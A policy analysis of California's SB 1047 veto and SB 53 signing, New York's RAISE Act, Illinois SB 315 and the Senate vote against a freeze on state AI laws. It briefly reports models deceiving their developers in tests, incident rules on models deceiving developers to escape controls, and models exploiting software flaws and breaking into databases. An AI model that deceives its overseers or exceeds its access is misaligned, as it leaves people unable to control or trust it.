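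The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill because of his ambitions is also too flexible to test, since commentators could have explained a signature the same way just as easily. Most voters who heard a description of the bill liked it, and signing it had influential Democratic support in Hollywood. Elon Musk's endorsement probably didn't help, because he and Newsom had fallen out by then.

Ball suggested that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Newsom knew the bill was popular. The September 30 deadline is enough to explain the date.

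Of these explanations, concern for California's AI industry has the best support. Newsom raised it unprompted before the veto and repeated it in his veto message, and it fits views he had held for years. Lobbyists and members of Congress may have strengthened that concern or supplied arguments for it, but no account from inside his office shows that any of them changed his mind. The claim that catastrophic risks were unproven probably made the decision easier to defend. Even if the evidence for those risks had completely convinced him, he might still have vetoed the bill because he thought it would hurt the industry.

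### Why large majorities didn't protect the bill

Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received in 2024, or 15.7 percent, according to Micheli's *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (2024). That was close to the ten-year average of 15 percent, so vetoes that year were uncommon but not unusually frequent. Micheli's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* reports that Newsom vetoed 13.4 percent the following year.

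Newsom gave routine reasons for most of his vetoes. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* counted the reasons he had given by September 28, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. About 40 percent concerned the budget, and about 37 percent were objections to the policy itself. He called a few bills premature, including one to stop state agencies from replacing call center workers with AI. The lobbyist Chris Micheli told LAist that, by his estimate, political considerations affect only a small number of a governor's decisions.

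Strong support in the legislature did little to protect bills from a veto. CalMatters found that nearly all of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote, which is enough for an override. SB 1047 was an exception because it fell short of two-thirds in the Assembly, but a few more votes would have made little difference. The legislature last overrode a veto of a whole bill in July 1979, and its last override of any kind, on a single spending item, came in February 1980 (Micheli, 2024, *Data on California Veto Overrides*).

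The American Prospect (2023) reported that governors had issued more than 8,700 vetoes since then and that the legislature had overridden none of them. Some of the vetoed bills had passed unanimously. Democrats first won two-thirds of the seats in both chambers in 2012, enough to override any veto if they voted together, but they never overrode one.

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that legislators hold back from overriding vetoes out of party loyalty and self-protection. A governor who has lost an override is likely to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted against him. Democratic legislators who cared about SB 1047 would have had to risk several of their own bills to save it.

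After a veto, legislators usually try again the next year with a bill the governor is more likely to sign. Wiener said on the day of the veto he looked forward to working with the experts Newsom had just appointed.

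## Why was SB 53 signed one year later?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both dealt with catastrophic harm from frontier models. Between the veto and the signing, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice argued in a report that lawmakers didn't need to see such harm before acting. Of the responses to the charge that these risks are science fiction, their report seems the most likely to have changed an outcome. But SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, and that probably explains more of Newsom's decision to sign it.

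### What changed in a year

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, release nothing unreasonably risky | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Expert advice | Newsom said the bill lacked an empirical basis | His own expert group had reported in June |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favorable, no endorsement | Endorsed the bill |
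| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Congress | Prominent House Democrats opposed the bill | The US Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws |
| Governor's role | Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's input earlier | Wiener thanked Newsom for helping to refine the bill |

So much changed at once that the comparison can't isolate one cause. Some explanations fit the details better than others, though.

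The last row may matter a great deal, because a governor is much more likely to sign a bill that his own staff have helped to write. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener as saying he was grateful to the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation".

SB 53 also changed during 2025. When the Senate first passed it in May, it covered only CalCompute, the public computing cluster that had been part of SB 1047, and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiener added the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, three weeks after the experts finished their work.

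### What the experts said about evidence

Three academics led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had publicly attacked SB 1047, so opponents couldn't easily dismiss the report as the work of that bill's supporters.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Following an international scientific review, it sorted AI's risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent had already done clear harm. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control, the evidence was unclear but growing. Experts disagreed about whether these dangers were decades away or could arrive within months.

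This conceded a good deal to critics who had called catastrophic harm unproven. But the experts did not conclude that the state should wait. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Researchers can also use theory, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave.
2. Early choices are hard to undo. Some of the internet's original design decisions lasted long after their risks had emerged.
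3. Companies may know more than the public about the dangers of their products, and may hide it, as tobacco companies did.
4. The state should therefore make AI companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. Lawmakers will then have better evidence for their next decision.

To illustrate the first step, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The principle is sound, but the example makes the case for AI look stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do from well-tested theory. No comparable theory exists for predicting what the next frontier model will be able to do, and their report describes the science of testing AI as immature.

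The fourth step is more persuasive because a skeptic can accept it without believing in the catastrophe. If the danger is imaginary, the companies' tests should find little, and publishing the results should do little damage. Anthropic had made a similar appeal to skeptics in 2024, when it proposed punishing most developers only after a disaster.

The experts also had newer evidence than Wiener had been able to offer in 2024, when one of his own witnesses acknowledged that existing models did not pose these risks. They reported that:

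- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.
- OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

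This evidence was a much better answer to the complaint that the harm was unproven, but it wasn't proof. Most of it came from companies testing their own models, and a model that answers questions about viruses well may not help a novice much in a laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues also described models that deceived their developers in tests, but called the effects "currently benign".

### What Wiener took from the report

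Senator Scott Wiener borrowed the experts' language almost immediately. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, repeats their slogan "trust, but verify" and quotes their finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown. Wiener said he wanted SB 53 to become "the most scientific and fair law it can be", a direct reply to Newsom's demand for a law based on science.

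The release also presents the bill as a way to make companies keep promises they had already made. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary commitments to test their models and publish safety protocols. Wiener had used this argument for SB 1047 too, but it fitted SB 53 better because SB 1047 would have added duties well beyond those promises, such as yearly audits.

Wiener adopted the experts' language more freely than their recommendations. The comparison below uses their report and the September 2025 analysis by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

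| What the experts advised | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Focus on risks beyond those of older tools such as search engines | Excluded harm from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form |
| Make companies explain how they assess and reduce risks | Required large developers to publish this |
| Combine mandatory reports of incidents from developers with voluntary ones from users | Did both |
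| Consider protecting employees who report dangers that break no law | Protected some employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk |
| Make it easy to update the rules on who is covered | Told a state department to recommend updates every year, but left the decision to the legislature |
| Have outsiders verify companies' safety claims | Required companies only to describe how they use outside evaluators |
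| Avoid generic thresholds based on the size of a company | Put the main duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

The bill followed the advice closely where doing so cost companies little. The two clearest departures, in the last two rows, each reduced either the number of companies with heavy duties or the cost of complying. In July, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had explained that a revenue threshold would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. So the experts' authority was not enough to keep a recommendation in the bill when there was a political reason to drop it.

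### What the late amendments removed

In early September, Wiener narrowed SB 53 again to address opponents' concerns. Successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, disappearing from the text. According to the committee's staff, the amendments also:

- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
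- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- let companies send their assessments of models used only internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them.

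*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The staff's account supports this, though Wiener may also have wanted to secure Newsom's signature.

These concessions softened the opposition more than Wiener's 2024 concessions had. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless he amended it further, which implied that they would accept some version. No major AI developer appears under its own name in the committee's list of opponents, whereas Google and OpenAI had both objected to SB 1047 directly.

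In 2024, the Chamber and its allies called the risk of AI-assisted weapons "speculative". A year later, they complained in the three associations' joint letter that SB 53 would miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", because its main duties covered only large companies. They mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoted the experts' warning about company-size thresholds.

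This doesn't prove that the Chamber had come to believe in AI catastrophes, since it represents many large companies, which have an obvious interest in making smaller competitors follow the same rules. But lobbyists choose arguments they expect to work, so the Chamber apparently no longer thought calling the risk speculative would help. Chamber of Progress, which had made the best-known version of the charge that such risks were science fiction, still opposed the bill outright.

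### Why Anthropic endorsed it

In its endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It told the Assembly committee that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also worried that developers might cut back their safety programs to compete, and wanted a law that held them all to the same standard.

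Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar explanation in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He had been concerned about how prescriptive SB 1047 was, but thought SB 53 could go further.

Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53 because it preferred the new requirements. The experts' report can't have persuaded the company that the danger was real, because it had said so throughout the fight over SB 1047. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, also emphasized how modest SB 53 was. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes him praising the bill's "respect for technical reality" and "measure of legislative restraint".

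### How the votes compared

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate concurred by 29–8 the next day. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms the Senate vote, which some summaries wrongly attribute to the Assembly. The other totals here are from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and the committee's analysis.

| Date in 2025 | Vote | Yes–no | The bill at that point |
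|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate floor | 37–0 | Whistleblowers and CalCompute only |
| July 16 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 10–0 | Safety plans and incident reports added |
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 | Before the September amendments |
| September 11 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 12–1 | Narrowed |
| September 12 | Assembly floor | 59–7 | Narrowed |
| September 13 | Senate floor (concurrence) | 29–8 | Narrowed |

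The bill barely regulated frontier models when the Senate passed it unanimously in May, so that vote doesn't show whether senators supported regulating them. All ten Republican senators voted for it. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of those who voted no in September must have supported the earlier version.

The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was almost the same as its 30–9 vote on SB 1047. SB 53 was much milder, followed a report from the governor's experts and had Anthropic's endorsement, but it received no more yes votes there than SB 1047 had.

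The Assembly was different. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) prints the names without parties. Sorted by party, they compare with SB 1047 like this:

| Yes / no / not voting | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 / 7 / 9 | 55 / 0 / 5 |
| Republicans | 2 / 9 / 6 | 4 / 7 / 9 |

Democratic opposition had disappeared, at least from the record. The votes that members added after the roll closed also suggest this. A Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) gave the Assembly's count as 45–7, probably the total at closing. If so, members later added 14 yes votes and no opposing votes, whereas the late votes on SB 1047 had split seven to seven.

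Elections account for part of the improvement. Of the 16 Democrats who voted no or did not vote on SB 1047, only nine were still in the Assembly a year later, and seven of them voted for SB 53.

| Assembly member | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacqui Irwin (D) | No | Yes |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris (D) | No | Yes |
| Avelino Valencia (D) | No | Yes |
| Diane Dixon (R) | No | Yes |
| Tasha Boerner (D) | Not voting | Yes |
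| Stephanie Nguyen (D) | Not voting | Yes |
| Liz Ortega (D) | Not voting, probably absent | Yes |
| Sharon Quirk-Silva (D) | Not voting | Yes |
| Jasmeet Bains (D) | No | Not voting |
| Joe Patterson (R) | No | Not voting |
| Jesse Gabriel (D) | Yes | Not voting |
| Tina McKinnor (D) | Yes | Not voting, probably absent |
| James Ramos (D) | Yes | Not voting |

Bains, Gabriel and Ramos voted on the bills just before and after SB 53, so they were probably in the building. McKinnor missed both those votes as well.

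No such reversals happened in 2024, when nobody moved from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it. Either of two changes could explain Irwin's. In June 2024, she had relayed critics' complaint that SB 1047 was premature and doubted that the state could hire the staff to carry it out. By September 2025, the governor's experts had answered the first concern about as well as anyone could, and SB 53 had made the second much less serious because it created no new regulator to judge whether models were safe.

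Petrie-Norris and Valencia voted against SB 1047 without speaking on the floor, so their objections to it are even less clear. An Assembly member who disliked SB 1047 for any of the usual reasons, such as liability, cost or the effect on start-ups, could have found SB 53 acceptable.

### Newsom's two messages

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave the experts a prominent role. He wrote that their report "provides us with a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and that SB 53 built on it. But he did not mention most of the other objections he had raised a year earlier.

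| Subject | Veto message, 2024 | Signing message, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading | The experts had supplied a roadmap |
| Small but dangerous models | A law for the largest models could give false security | Not mentioned |
| How people use a model | SB 1047 ignored it | Not mentioned |
| Acting early | The state can't wait for a catastrophe | The state should regulate proactively |
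| Federal government | A California-only approach might be justified | California should align with federal standards if they are at least as strong |
| California's AI industry | Home to most of the leading companies | The same, and a reason for other places to copy the law |

SB 53 partly met Governor Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology by requiring yearly recommendations on which developers to cover. He signed it even though it did not address his objections about small models and how people use AI.

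Newsom did not name any finding from the report that had changed his mind. He referred to public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but not to pathogens, virology tests or models that deceive their developers. If the new evidence had convinced him, he would have had good reason to mention some of it, especially after publicly demanding it.

### Did the argument work, or did the bill just require less?

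The first evidence that this argument mattered is its timing. Newsom asked for evidence, his experts provided it in a report, and Wiener built their advice into SB 53. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed the new bill and cited the report as a reason. No reply in 2024 to the charge that the risks were science fiction had a comparable effect.

The report may also have given Newsom a reason to change course, which he needed more than persuasion. After his veto message, signing another frontier AI bill without new research would have looked inconsistent. Because he had commissioned the report and a critic of the earlier bill had co-led it, he could sign without admitting that the veto was a mistake.

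Still, the lighter requirements explain more of the details. If growing evidence of danger had been the main reason, SB 53 would probably have been at least as strict as the bill Newsom had vetoed, or at least kept the outside checks that the experts recommended. Instead, it imposed lighter duties even though the evidence had grown. The committee's staff called the bill "very light-touch", and Anthropic and Ball praised it for what it left out. Newsom's worry about California's AI industry, which was probably his strongest reason for the veto, also applied much less to a law that mostly required companies to publish documents.

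Newsom could have vetoed SB 53 too, even though it was a light bill, and several industry groups did not want such a bill to reach him. The attempt in Congress to block state AI laws gave him another reason to sign, since he could present California as filling a gap left by Washington, as his office did in its announcement. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, noted that other states might use the law as a template unless Congress overrode it.

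Newsom probably would not have signed SB 53 without its lighter duties. The report probably helped, but he might have signed the same text without it. We can't test this because nobody sent him a disclosure bill in 2024.

Neither explanation involves anyone abandoning the view that AI catastrophes were fiction. Newsom had already rejected that view in his veto message. The report gave him a respectable way to act on a risk he had accepted in principle, through a law that California's companies could tolerate.

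### How the law has worked since

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over an AI system.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide says that risks that were hypothetical when Newsom signed the bill had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The guide presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws and a first step that California needs to build on. It recommends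 stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

The writers are well informed but not neutral. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Cuéllar had co-led the expert group before joining Anthropic. Another writer now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. They have reason to favor the approach, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

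Under the September 2025 amendments, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into a company's database but hurt nobody, although the experts had wanted the state to collect this kind of early warning.

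## What decided the votes in New York, Illinois and the US Senate?

Three later votes were far more lopsided than California's on SB 1047. New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 with no votes against it in the state House. Rebuttals to the charge that AI risks are science fiction explain very little of this. New York's legislature passed a strict bill that the governor then cut back, Illinois's bill had the support of two leading developers, and the Republicans who defeated the freeze talked mostly about children, musicians and the powers of the states.

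### New York's easy vote and hard negotiation

The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1, and the Assembly passed it 119–22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Only two Republicans in California's Assembly had voted for SB 1047.

The bill New York legislators supported was closer to SB 1047 than to the law the state eventually enacted, because it still banned unreasonably risky releases. It won a large bipartisan majority without Anthropic's endorsement and with no frontier AI law in another state to serve as an example. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly criticized the bill as too broad.

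The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, cited expert opinion and the bill's limited scope, much as Senator Scott Wiener had in California. Gounardes told TechCrunch that the people who knew AI best thought these risks were very likely. He also said he had designed the bill to spare start-ups and academic researchers. The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Opponents outside the legislature warned that it would hold the United States back against its rivals, burden small companies or lead developers to withhold their best models from New York. None of these objections depends on AI catastrophes being unlikely.

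The majorities are limited evidence of how strongly legislators supported the bill. New York governors often ask for changes to a bill after it has passed, as a condition of signing it, so a legislator could vote for strict duties and expect Governor Kathy Hochul to soften them. The vote also came near the end of the session, when members consider many bills with little time for each.

Hochul took nearly all the time the law allowed her to decide on the bill, while the technology industry lobbied against it. She proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with language modeled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides eventually agreed to start from SB 53 and add several stricter provisions.

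| Subject | Bill the legislature passed, June 2025 | Version agreed with Hochul, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, or $30 million for repeats | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |
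| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, against 15 days in California |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The legislators also won requirements that developers describe their safety measures "in detail", where California requires them to describe only their approach, and that they pay for the new office. But the legislators had already lost the original bill's requirement for outside audits. *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report that attributes its removal to industry opposition.

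Hochul asked for the December rewrite, but her reason is less clear. Lobbyists may have persuaded her, or she may have preferred a standard shared by two large states, the reason she emphasized when she signed. Either reason would have led her to the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final law.

Hochul's rewrite is better evidence of whether the science-fiction charge had any influence. It removed duties but kept the provisions on catastrophes and added an office to deal with them. She would have had little reason to do that if she found these dangers too fanciful for legislation. Her cuts are roughly what we would expect from a governor worried about the cost to industry.

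### How Illinois passed mandatory audits in sixteen days

SB 315 was an old placeholder bill until Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment with the AI text on May 11, 2026. The House passed it 16 days later. These are the main votes in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate Executive Committee, first AI text | 13–0 |
| May 20 | Senate Executive Committee, revised text | 13–0 |
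| May 21 | Senate floor | 52–5 |
| May 26 | House Executive Committee | 12–0 |
| May 27 | House floor | 110–0 |

Most of the bargaining happened before the first of these votes. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two very long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, and private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital.

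Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that would also have required companies to report safety incidents involving children and to maintain a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. She moved to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Anthropic had supported the stricter House version, so another party probably drew the red line on children.

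The negotiators apparently found it easier to agree on catastrophes than on harm to children. But senators also addressed present harms, voting 57–0 for a separate bill that would make AI companies detect signs that a user might be suicidal and refer that person to a crisis service.

### What companies and trade groups told the committees

In April, OpenAI had endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time. The next month, Miller reports, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield and had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a common approach to safety.

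Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but she also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in creating "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Ann O'Leary, another OpenAI executive, endorsed SB 315 on the same grounds.

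Anthropic's lobbyist James Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported the bill too. After the House vote, Anthropic said that SB 315 made practices the leading labs already followed voluntarily a baseline for every leading developer. Wiener had said much the same about SB 1047, but few of the companies agreed with him in 2024.

The opposition concentrated on audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, told the committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, made several further objections:

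- No company in the country had accreditation to audit frontier models.
- Start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance.
- Companies that adapted open-source models might fall under the bill's definitions as the technology developed.
- Five hundred million dollars in revenue would soon not be very much for an AI company.
- Illinois was departing from the framework that all three states were supposed to share.

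Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, replied that specialist firms already did this kind of work and that large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could do it too. Representative Daniel Didech, the Democrat who carried the bill in the House, argued that the companies' support showed they could comply, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

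Didech's reply works for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for the start-ups Kudon represented. The start-ups had a simpler reason not to worry about audits, since only developers above the revenue threshold would need one. TechNet's objection was stronger. An auditor can check whether a company did what its safety framework promised, but there is no agreed standard for how good the framework should be. Wisor himself said after the signing that a company could follow its framework and still release something risky.

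John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, shared some of TechNet's doubts. On May 13 he said that nothing in the text would stop his "next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. Amendments the following week set qualifications for auditors, specified what an audit must cover and protected company secrets. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes the changes to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments also clarified that the bill created no civil liability, so private citizens could not sue under it.

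Curran came closest to being a swing legislator in the Illinois case. His stated objection was about auditors. After the rules on auditors were changed, he voted for the revised text in committee, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) records, and became a co-sponsor a week later.

### Did anyone in Illinois call it science fiction?

Nobody quoted in the news coverage of SB 315 called the whole subject a fantasy, as Chamber of Progress had two years earlier. News reports leave out most of what people say in a hearing, so somebody may have made the charge in passing, but it was clearly not one of the main objections. Kudon's last complaint was that Illinois had departed from the California and New York model, so he too was treating that model as settled.

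The sponsors made little effort to prove that a catastrophe was possible. One of Edly-Allen's main arguments was that AI was spreading quickly. She said Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT only two months. Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports her other main argument, that lawmakers couldn't take the same approach to AI as they had to social media, which they had barely regulated until recently. She also wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

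The social media comparison is probably better suited to a legislature than a technical argument, because every member has seen the effects of social media and few can judge the results of a test for biological weapons risk. Like Wiener's version in California, though, the comparison is not evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely.

Didech gave the plainest reply to the charge that the harms were theoretical at the signing ceremony on July 6, too late to affect a vote. He cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water utility, and alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. The shooting and the utility attack were better examples than Wiener had in 2024 because they had actually happened, but Didech did not say that either came close to the scale of harm that SB 315 covers.

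Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who led the House Democrats' working group on AI, said in May that new laws should address "the real harms that we're seeing in the world". That sounds a little like the crowding-out complaint, but she became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors on the day it passed the House.

### Why was the vote nearly unanimous?

Democrats could have passed SB 315 without Republican votes, since they held 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House. The Republican support needs explaining. At least 12 Republicans voted yes in the Senate and at least 32 in the House, whereas only four of the 20 Republicans in California's Assembly had voted for SB 53, which required less of companies.

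The Republicans were still willing to vote against the majority. Two days before the House vote, 29 members voted against waiving a House rule to speed up the bill's committee hearing. None of them voted against the bill itself.

New AI capabilities may help explain the votes. Wisor testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. This was much stronger evidence than California's legislators had heard in 2024, and it may well have made the subject seem less exotic. But New York's Republicans had supported a stricter bill a year earlier, when the evidence was weaker, and no Illinois legislator is reported to have changed position because of Wisor's testimony.

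The evidence for **developer support** is stronger, particularly as an explanation of the audits. Industry opposition got the audit requirement removed in New York. In Illinois, the two best-known developers accepted audits, and the requirement survived objections from TechNet and the start-ups. A Republican worried about harming the industry could point out that much of it wanted the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also partly credits a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, which fits OpenAI's reversal.

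**Existing laws** help explain why developers supported SB 315. They already had to publish safety frameworks in California and would soon have to do so in New York. A third law with nearly the same definitions added little work apart from the audits, and it helped build the national standard they wanted. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the US AI market. On the day the House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The second and third explanations therefore partly overlap, since the California and New York laws made SB 315 easier for developers to support.

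Near-unanimity was also ordinary for technology bills in Illinois that month. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) lists several that passed the Senate at about the same time:

| Bill | Senate vote |
|---|---|
| Detecting users at risk of suicide | 57–0 |
| Limits on bots that buy event tickets | 57–0 |
| Telling callers that they are talking to an automated system | 56–1 |
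| Letting customers opt out of the sale of sensitive data | 54–3 |
| **SB 315, frontier AI** | **52–5** |
| Ban on landlords coordinating rents through shared software | 34–21 |

SB 315 was a little more controversial than most of these bills, but the one that divided senators was about rent, which is not a speculative subject. It threatened the income of landlords, who are organized in every district. This resembles California in 2024, where bills on AI discrimination and harm to children failed while SB 1047 passed. An AI bill's chances seem to depend more on who would lose money than on how speculative its subject is.

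Dougherty reports that all five senators who voted against SB 315 were Republicans, but doesn't give their reasons. The best guess is that they had doubts about the audits, because Republicans and trade groups raised those doubts in committee. They may also have agreed with President Donald Trump, who had signed an order discouraging states from regulating AI. No statement from any of the five supports either explanation.

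Eight Republican senators co-sponsored the bill, seven of them only after the Senate had passed it. Signing on that late carried little political risk, but it suggests that they expected credit rather than trouble for supporting the bill. In the House, the Republican leader Tony McCombie became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the vote.

### What 99 senators voted for

The fight in Washington was over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote this freeze as a condition on federal broadband money, because Senate rules allow only budget matters in such a bill. The freeze would have affected laws on deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions, as well as any future law on catastrophic harm.

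Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was pivotal. Her state is home to much of the country music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate artists' voices. On June 29, 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The freeze would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI systems.

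Critics pointed out that almost any useful law burdens somebody, so the condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the provision could let big technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to adopt her amendment removing the freeze. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote.

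Far fewer senators had opposed the freeze than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to strike it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat supported the amendment, it needed only four Republican votes. After Blackburn left the deal, the freeze was clearly going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain from going on record against child safety groups. The arguments that mattered were the ones that persuaded the first few Republicans.

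Those arguments were mostly about three things:

- **Child safety.** Blackburn had worked for years on a federal bill to protect children online and did not want states to lose their own protections before Congress acted.
- **Artists' rights.** Musicians wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's, and Blackburn represented many of them.
- **States' authority.** Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the freeze. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the freeze was in it, and that it violated states' rights.

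Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed national protections for children and privacy, which implies that she could accept preemption afterwards.

Catastrophic risk played a smaller part. Greene came closest to raising it when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, another Republican critic of the freeze, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that September to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. Some Republicans took the danger seriously, but a senator who thought AI catastrophes were fiction could still have voted to strike the freeze for any of the other three reasons.

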